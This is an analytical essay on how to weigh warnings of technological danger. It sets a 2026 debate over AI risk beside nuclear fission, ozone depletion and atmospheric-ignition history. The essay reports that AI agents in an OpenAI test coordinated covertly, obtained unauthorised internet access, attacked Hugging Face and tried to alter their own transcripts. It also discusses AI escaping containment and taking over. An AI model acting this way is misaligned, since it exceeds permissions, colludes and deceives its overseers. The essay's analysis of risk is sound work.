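# Past technical warnings and how to weigh new ones: what history can and cannot say about claims of transformative danger

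## What a technical warning claims and how it can turn out

A technical warning is a claim by people with relevant technical knowledge that a technology will or may cause serious harm. Physicists gave such warnings about nuclear chain reactions in the 1930s, chemists about the ozone layer in the 1970s, and programmers in the 1990s about computers that stored the year as two digits. Some of the dangers proved real, some forecasts of disaster failed badly, and some warnings are hard to score because people took precautions and we cannot know what would have happened without them. People who dispute current warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this record, but they can only draw conclusions from it if they know what a warning has to get right to count as correct.

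### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They call a better future possible but "not guaranteed" in the text reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

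Much stronger statements followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a line that Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes with little sympathy. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low but worried about later systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful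 risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

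Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, with correspondingly large benefits and dangers. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, and two founders of modern AI research, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

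Critics usually reply that such predictions have always failed. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, presents AI as the latest panic, after a series that all proved wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a similar pattern but acknowledges that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. Other critics address the technology directly. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that an escaped virus worries him more.

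### Five claims inside one warning

A full warning contains five claims: that the technology is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that a mechanism leads from it to harm, that the harm will reach a given scale, and that nothing will stop it. Any of them can be wrong even if the others are right, and people who seem to disagree about AI in general often disagree about one of the five.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport denies that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is within reach, writing that nobody knows how to build one or whether one can exist. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept itself. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that extends from animals through humans to machines, because any intelligent system solves some problems well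 and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that the warning needs only the ordinary sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will at some point pass humans. That seems a fair answer to Pinker's objection, but comparing two past models cannot settle whether later ones will pass humans.

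The dates differ more than the headlines suggested. Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027, Coxon's decade around 2030, and Hubinger's in 2036. Chan and colleagues date a different event, writing that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That could happen on time without causing any harm.

A mechanism is the stated chain of causes from the technology to the harm, specific enough for others to check each step. Chan and colleagues describe part of such a chain. AI systems that do research enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. The balance between these two effects is measured by r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below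 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The paper cites central estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

Other things may well get in the way: shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that last three months or more. According to the paper, on the limited data available, the explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

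The steps from fast progress to mass death are less well specified. Chan and colleagues describe people losing the expertise to spot faults, and misaligned systems corrupting their successors or escaping containment. They give a range of possible outcomes, the most extreme being extinction. Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Researchers can reach definite conclusions when they specify a route. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command and control systems, but that this could change if AI entered the chain of decision or gained unauthorised access.

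The warnings also differ in scale. Amodei wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which Gulf News reported as "billions". Christiano said that most people could die, and Hubinger meant everyone. Evidence that agents can cause financial damage on the scale Amodei described only weakly supports the claim that they could kill everyone.

Warnings usually leave unstated the claim that nothing will stop the harm. Several of the people who issued warnings in 2026 clearly rejected that claim, since they were asking governments to stop the harm.

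Newport accepts some of the bundled claims and rejects others. He dismisses superintelligence, but he regards the Hugging Face attack as a good sample of the harm to expect, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks the companies could avoid that harm entirely. A warning can also turn out to be only partly right. Suppose that in mid-2027 a swarm of agents builds a botnet that survives for weeks and costs its victims five billion dollars before defenders remove it. Amodei would have been right about the technology, the date and the mechanism, but wrong about the scale by a factor of at least forty.

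The probability of harm by a single route is the product of the probabilities of the five claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If each claim is 80% likely, the overall probability is 33%. For an overall probability of 10%, each claim needs to be about 63% likely. This weakens the warnings less than it may appear to, because a technology can have several routes to harm, and the others remain if one is closed.

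### Hits, false alarms, misses and averted harm

Two questions sort most outcomes: whether anyone with technical knowledge gave an effective warning, and whether the danger was real.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent, or far smaller than claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gave an effective warning | Hit | False alarm |
| Experts denied the danger, or nobody gave an effective warning | Miss | Correct reassurance or silence |

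A warning is a hit if later evidence confirms the harm or the causal process it claimed. It is a false alarm if later evidence shows that the danger does not exist or is smaller than claimed. A miss is a real danger that experts denied or that nobody effectively warned about. In the fourth case, experts were rightly calm about a technology, and few people write histories of such cases.

The definitions of a hit and a false alarm overlap. The hypothetical 2027 botnet would meet both, because it would confirm the causal process Amodei described but refute his claim about scale. Scoring the five claims separately removes the contradiction. If the whole warning must get a single verdict, two careful historians could disagree about which one to give.

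Averted harm is harm that would have occurred without the precautions the warning prompted. It has no cell of its own in the table, whose columns depend on H₀, the harm that follows if nobody takes precautions. H₁ is the harm that follows if people do take them. In a false alarm, H₀ is zero or far smaller than the warning claimed. In a fully averted harm, H₀ is large and H₁ is zero. Once people have acted, an observer sees only H₁, so the two cases can look the same, with a warning and expensive precautions but no harm afterward.

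Investigators can sometimes learn about H₀ indirectly, by testing the causal process through experiment or measurement, or by looking for countries, firms or periods in which people skipped the precautions. Because the process can be tested, a warning counts as a hit if its process is confirmed, even if the harm never came. Where neither kind of evidence exists, the case stays unscored. Someone who counts all such cases as false alarms will conclude that warnings are nearly always wrong, while someone who counts them all as averted harms will conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

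The Hugging Face attack confirmed, on a small scale, part of the process Amodei describes. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. So agents can act together outside their assigned task, which is one step in that process. We don't yet know whether they could keep control of a large part of the internet.

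### "Will happen", "has a 10% chance" and "will happen unless we act"

A warning that a harm will happen by 2030 is the easiest kind to test, because it is false if 2030 ends without the harm. Hardly any of the statements of 2026 take this form. Even Amodei wrote that a swarm *could be capable* of seizing the internet within a year. That is a claim about ability, so a year without a giant botnet would not refute it. A better test would be for evaluators in September 2027 to give the best agents the task in a sealed copy of a network and see whether they succeed.

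A single outcome can rarely refute a warning that gives the harm a 10% chance. Hubinger puts the risk of human extinction over the decade at 10%. Suppose a critic puts it at 0.1%, and an onlooker thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. Nobody would be left to compare them after an extinction, so the onlooker can only learn from survival. Hubinger's figure gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2036, and the critic's gives it a 99.9% chance. If humanity does survive, the onlooker's confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

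Evidence against such a figure therefore has to come from the forecaster's other predictions taken together or from the reasons for the number. Hubinger's stated reason is that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, so a method that demonstrably worked would undercut his estimate well before 2036. His "more than" is a weakness, since 11% and 90% both satisfy it. Christiano's "meaningful risk" has no figure attached, and it is hard to say what result would count against it.

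A warning that harm will come unless people act is tested by what happens when nobody acts. If people ignore the warning and no harm comes, the warning was wrong. If they act and no harm comes, they have learned little about whether it was right. If they act and the harm comes anyway, the danger was real and the remedy was too weak.

By November the argument had moved towards how much people would have to do to avoid disaster, with Amodei and Mowshowitz agreeing that the outcome depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and claimed that the right choices could make the risks very small. He proposed legislation that would include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.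 Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate".

Suppose governments adopt Amodei's rules and ten years pass without a catastrophe. Amodei could credit the rules, and Newport could say there was never a superintelligence to restrain. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know what happened at developers that ignored the rules while building equally capable systems.

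People who repeat a warning also tend to leave out its condition. A New York Times essay, published in Romanian by Antena 3 as *Gândirea apocaliptică*, argues that people who describe a fate in order to avoid it come to sound like prophets. Critics then judge the warning as an unconditional prediction.

The open letter makes a weaker claim than any of these. Its signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Evidence that the tools' drawbacks outweigh the value of that option would refute the claim, but a decade without the feared harm would not.

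### Confidence and the strength of the evidence

Confidence is the probability that someone states, and the strength of the evidence is how much reliable observation and reasoning supports it. The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. For example, 50% may be a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads both for a coin that has landed heads half the time in ten thousand tosses and for a strange coin that nobody has tossed. Ten heads in a row should change the estimate considerably for the strange coin but hardly at all for the other.

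Broad and Metz report that NASA, which runs its asteroid assessments on supercomputers, puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. A good deal of physics supports that estimate. Hubinger's figure for AI is far higher and rests on a researcher's judgement about machines that do not yet exist. Chan and colleagues offer more evidence than Hubinger's post did but claim less. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude that there is a coherent pathway to an intelligence explosion that the existing evidence does not rule out.

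Reassurance needs evidence as much as alarm does. Etzioni's "very far away" and Newport's view that superintelligence is many key innovations away are both confident claims. Newport also dismisses self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but the age of the idea has no bearing on the value of r. The critics whom Broad and Metz interviewed make a better point, that many AI researchers feared extinction before the technology had shown much power. If so, their fear cannot have originally come from the recent evidence, although that evidence may still support it.

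Words such as "low" make the confusion worse because they can describe odds that most people would not accept when boarding an aircraft. Broad and Metz write that scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life as "low, if not zero", then cite the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a century.

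Where the evidence is weak, new data can change an estimate a lot, and AI companies already hold some of the data that matter most. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making developers report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on those figures. If r were reliably below 1, the first step of their argument would fail.

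## Warnings with a known mechanism: the nuclear chain reaction and the ozone layer

Two twentieth-century warnings described a mechanism that other scientists could test, and tests confirmed both. In the 1930s a physicist warned that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, and in 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. Both histories are messier than the usual retellings. The physicist spent five years on the wrong elements, and the official estimate of ozone loss had fallen to a few per cent just before scientists reported a hole over Antarctica.

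### Energy without a trigger, 1903 to 1933

In 1903 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps awaited only a suitable detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) credits him with the first public warning about atomic energy. He had good evidence that the energy existed, since radium stayed warmer than its surroundings without any fuel. Precise measurements of atomic masses later let physicists calculate how much energy a nuclear change would release. But Soddy had no way to let the energy out. He acknowledged that the break-up of one radioactive atom had no effect on its neighbours, whereas each reaction in a chemical explosive sets off the next.

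Scientists argued about this for thirty years without getting much further. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, made one of the better arguments for calm when he pointed out that only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these make up less than 1% of matter. This may have been a fair answer to the fear that someone would blow up the whole globe, but it didn't address the fear of a bomb, because 1% of what miners can reach is still a great deal of material.

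In 1932, in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt), but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electronvolts, the machine would use over 100,000 times as much energy as the reactions released. In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

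Reports of the speech soon dropped the qualifier. Nature's *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) called such hopes "the merest moonshine", and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) said experiments had "proved" as much. The reporters were not entirely to blame, since in another record of the speech Rutherford added that success was unlikely ever to come. He was more careful in January 1936. He said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy, which turned out to be almost exactly what was missing.

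### Szilard's idea and his wrong elements

The moonshine remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London when the Nazis took power. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction.

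In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that Szilard sketched the idea the day after Rutherford's speech. According to Badash and colleagues, however, Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, which was hopeless given the known hit rates, and the cool reception may have led him to consider neutrons. In this account Rutherford was right to reject the proposal he heard, which makes the story a weaker example of expert complacency.

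Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, he told the government there was a small but real possibility of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". But he had no workable fuel. His first candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong, and his later hope, indium, failed too. The leading British physicists thought his reactions unworkable, and they were right about every reaction he had proposed by then. In the last days of December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

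### What an outsider should have believed in 1933

An essay in UnHerd uses this case to argue for taking AI risk seriously. It argues that a layperson in 1933 could not judge between Soddy and Rutherford, so should have been uncertain, and that uncertainty about a weapon able to destroy cities is a good reason to be scared. The conclusion seems about right, but expert disagreement is weak support for it, because experts also disagree when one side is plainly mistaken. A layperson who counted eminent names would have been reassured anyway. Three American scientists backed Rutherford in the press, Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal was becoming more remote as knowledge advanced.

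A careful outsider could have done better by checking each step separately. Measured masses showed that the energy was there. Rutherford's figures showed that bombarding atoms with charged particles used more energy than it released. Nobody knew whether neutrons could produce a net gain, because nobody had tested the ninety or so known elements for a reaction that neutrons start and that releases further neutrons. Szilard kept his version of this condition secret, but the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said openly in 1934 that "one is all set" if someone found such a reaction.

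So the bomb was possible only by a method nobody had tried. An outsider might reasonably have put the chance at 5% or 10% within a generation. It would have been hard to justify 50% without a candidate element, or 0.1% before the elements had been tested. Even a 5% chance was worth checking. Szilard thought £2,000 would pay for testing the elements one by one, but he could not raise the money. Meanwhile, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934 and splitting it without knowing. They thought the products were probably new elements heavier than uranium.

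### Fission and the multiplication factor

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium has little more than half uranium's atomic mass. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. Szilard now had a candidate element for a chain reaction, and within weeks he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his request.

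Whether uranium would do depended on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. It is the product of two quantities:

k = (neutrons released per fission) × (share of them that cause another fission)

If k is below 1, the chain dies out. At k = 0.9, a single fission leads to about ten fissions, counting the first, and at k = 0.99, to about a hundred. At exactly 1, the reaction continues steadily, as in a reactor. Above 1, it grows until the fuel runs out or the heat blows the material apart. A small change in the materials can therefore turn a harmless experiment into a reactor or a bomb.

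Suppose k = 2, so that each fission causes two more. After 10 generations there are about a thousand fissions in the latest generation, after 20 about a million, and after 80 about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total across all generations is then 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Each generation in a bomb takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. Half the energy comes from the last generation. If every atom split, the kilogram would release as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons of TNT. A real bomb releases less because it flies apart before all the atoms can split.

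Even physicists have poor intuition for doubling. In a spoken recollection published by Web of Stories, the full explosion takes about fifty steps, but fifty doublings would split less than a millionth of a gram of material.

### Counting neutrons and failing to keep the secret

Physicists were slow to see the danger even after fission was discovered. Frisch did not at first consider that fission might release extra neutrons. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that fission must release too few neutrons, since otherwise uranium deposits could not exist. Rutherford had used a similar argument to reassure a friend years earlier, saying that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

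Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, also doubted that there would be enough neutrons. When Szilard raised the need for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, part of a current campaign about AI risk, reports that Fermi explained he meant the possibility was remote, by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

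They could at least settle the facts by experiment. The few neutrons that fission released were hard to detect among the many needed to cause it. Szilard and Walter Zinn solved this by using a source that produced only slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from fission. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction barely possible. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction needs at least 40% of the neutrons to cause another fission.

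Szilard tried to keep these numbers from Germany. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but went along with the majority, and leading physicists in Britain and the United States promised to cooperate. Joliot refused because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and knew of a news release that wrongly reported that Americans had already published the result. His team's count appeared in Nature on 22 April 1939. Weart finds that it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect, and that it prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

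Warnings with a good mechanism have a disadvantage, because the measurement that would have persuaded a sceptic of the danger also showed weapons developers that the work was worth starting.

### A sound fact and a false reassurance, 1940

In *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, published in the May issue of Scientific American, Harrington (1940) described the fear that uranium samples at Columbia might blow up New York. Harrington then reported that Joliot's team had tested the reaction and found that it "runs down and stops like an unwound clock". The team had used a large mass of natural uranium under water and cautioned that the result might hold only for those conditions. Harrington repeated the caution but added that most scientists thought the result very likely held in general.

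The finding itself was sound. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and ordinary water absorbs more, so k stays below 1 in a mixture of the two. But engineers could use other materials. Very pure graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago used it to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. Engineers later separated out uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb and made plutonium in reactors for the Nagasaki bomb.

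The researcher Anders Sandberg discusses the article in a blog post of the same name, *Don't Worry*. He argues that a failure under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the danger requires the thing shown to be impossible. He sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. The comparison is useful for asking which of AI's limits engineers could remove, but it is not evidence that they will remove them.

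In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would work as a moderator, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain concluded that a bomb of separated uranium-235 was feasible, and Louis Turner at Princeton described the route to plutonium. None of them published these findings, because the scientists had finally accepted Szilard's case for secrecy. The open literature therefore looked more reassuring than the facts were, and even an outsider who weighed it fairly would have been misled.

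### The ozone warning of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, became popular because they hardly react with anything. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in Nature that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy these gases. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom could then go through a cycle:

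Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The cycle turns an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst and comes out unchanged, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. Since ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage to plants and animals.

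Other scientists could check nearly every link. Within a few years they had measured the reaction rates in laboratories and found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The size of the effect was much harder to pin down. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at roughly their current rate:

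| Year of the Academy's report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed during these years mainly because chemists remeasured a handful of reaction rates; the cycle itself was not in doubt. In 1977 they found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was much faster than they had thought, which raised the predicted ozone loss. Later corrections lowered it again. In 1984 a reasonable reader could have concluded that the danger was real but modest, and that the scientists of 1979 had exaggerated it.

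### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about a third lower in the southern spring than in earlier decades. Models had predicted a loss of a few per cent, decades in the future, with the greatest damage at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. The observed loss was already far larger, and most of it was at about half that height.

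The early models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and left out surfaces. In the Antarctic winter the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form there. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the two compounds that normally keep chlorine out of action react on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

In spring, sunlight splits the Cl₂, and the chlorine starts destroying ozone. The 1974 cycle would be slow at that height because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there. But two ClO molecules can combine, and sunlight then breaks up the product and frees both chlorine atoms, so the destruction continues without free oxygen atoms.

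Some scientists thought instead that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, instruments on a NASA aircraft flying into the hole measured chlorine monoxide (ClO) at more than a hundred times its normal level, rising steeply just where ozone dropped, which neither explanation predicted.

Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. The forecasts built on their work were wrong about where and how fast the ozone would be lost, and the reality was worse on both points. A warning based on a model that leaves out part of the process can understate the harm as easily as exaggerate it.

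### The Montreal Protocol and the world avoided

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the expedition had released its findings. The treaty first required countries to cut CFC use by half, and later amendments required a near-total phase-out. So the negotiators acted on a well-tested mechanism and an alarming observation while the link between the two was still in dispute.

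Researchers have estimated the harm that the treaty prevented by simulating the atmosphere without it. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and other institutions published a simulation in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. In that simulation, the world had lost two-thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes.

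The chemistry in this simulation deserves a good deal of trust because scientists had observed it over Antarctica. The economic assumption is less reliable, since it has people making more CFCs for decades while the ozone disappeared and their skin burned. Governments would probably have acted later and at greater cost, so the two-thirds figure describes a world in which nobody ever responds. Still, there is strong evidence that the precautions prevented serious harm, and few other precautions have such clear evidence behind them.

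### What the mechanism added

Soddy and his critics disagreed for three decades about whether anyone could release atomic energy, and neither side could name an experiment that would change the other's mind. Agreement came quickly once there was a candidate element and a number to measure. When Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, first heard of fission, he thought he had proved it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signal on an oscilloscope and was soon talking about neutrons, power and bombs.

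Even after the mechanism was confirmed, much remained uncertain, including whether anyone would use it to build a bomb. The American programme grew partly out of a warning that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt because they feared a German bomb, so the warning helped bring about the weapon. Szilard also misjudged the peaceful use of his discovery, doubting in January 1939 that nuclear power would ever be profitable.

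The AI warnings of 2026 have one quantity that resembles k, the returns to research effort (r) in Chan and colleagues' argument. Its threshold is also 1. Shortages of computing power or data could still slow progress, much as absorption in uranium-238 and water stopped the chain in Joliot's tank. Researchers can measure those limits, and the lesson of 1940 is that they should also ask which ones engineers could remove. Nobody has yet proposed a comparable quantity for the later steps, from rapid progress to mass death.

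## Dangers excluded by calculation: igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders

Szilard's warning held up when other physicists tested it. Physicists have also raised fears that they then ruled out by calculation, including that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and that a particle collider would destroy the planet. Nobody could test either one on a small scale first, so the decision to go ahead depended on calculation and on how far to trust it when a mistake could kill everyone.

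### Why the air does not burn

During the wartime bomb project, Edward Teller calculated that the heat of a fission explosion might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the worry to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Fusion joins light nuclei together, and air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough, the reaction would spread around the world.

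Emil Konopinski worked on the problem before the first bomb test in July 1945, and further calculations by Bethe and Teller seemed to confirm his reassuring results, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The best-known version of the argument is the Los Alamos report LA-602, but Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it in 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on extrapolating further from known facts.

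The report treats the fire as a budget. Fusion adds energy to a region of hot air. Electrons in that air give off radiation whenever nuclei deflect them, and because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. So the three physicists compared the two rates at each temperature T:

S(T) = (energy lost by radiation) / (energy released by fusion)

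They called S the safety factor. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the nuclear reaction dies out no matter how hot the bomb makes the air.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction likely to matter. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter and was smallest just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees), where S, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, was about 1.6.

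The report calls this thin margin disquieting. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The abstract, partly reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, puts the required volume at more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, escaping light would also take energy from the hot electrons, cooling the fireball even faster. The report also considers other fuels, such as the hydrogen in clouds of steam over a heated ocean, and finds them less dangerous than nitrogen.

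In the last paragraphs, the three physicists conceded a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and wrote that the complexity of their argument and its lack of a good experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". Later work supported their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to make the oceans explode. They found that seawater would need about twenty times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than it has, and that even then a bomb would have to release 20 million megatons to ignite it.

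### Three in a million, or impossible

Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, described the risk differently. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which he said he would have stopped if the chance of the explosion vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation put the chance slightly lower and the project continued. Bethe rejected this account in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes both men. It also calculates that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

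Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, tried to find out where Compton's number came from in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. LA-602 contains no probability and no result from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies and doesn't directly measure how likely that ratio is to be wrong. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the number through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Kent infers that Compton did state the figure, because he lived for three years after Buck's article and apparently never corrected it.

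Bethe was surely right that no calculation could have produced three in a million. But the physicists' conclusion that ignition was impossible rested on known physics and a list of reactions they believed to be complete. If Compton's number meant anything, it was a guess at the chance that they had overlooked something, which they could not calculate from their equations.

### The collider and the Moon

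A similar worry came up in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. People wondered in letters and newspaper articles whether the collider might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to review the possibilities.

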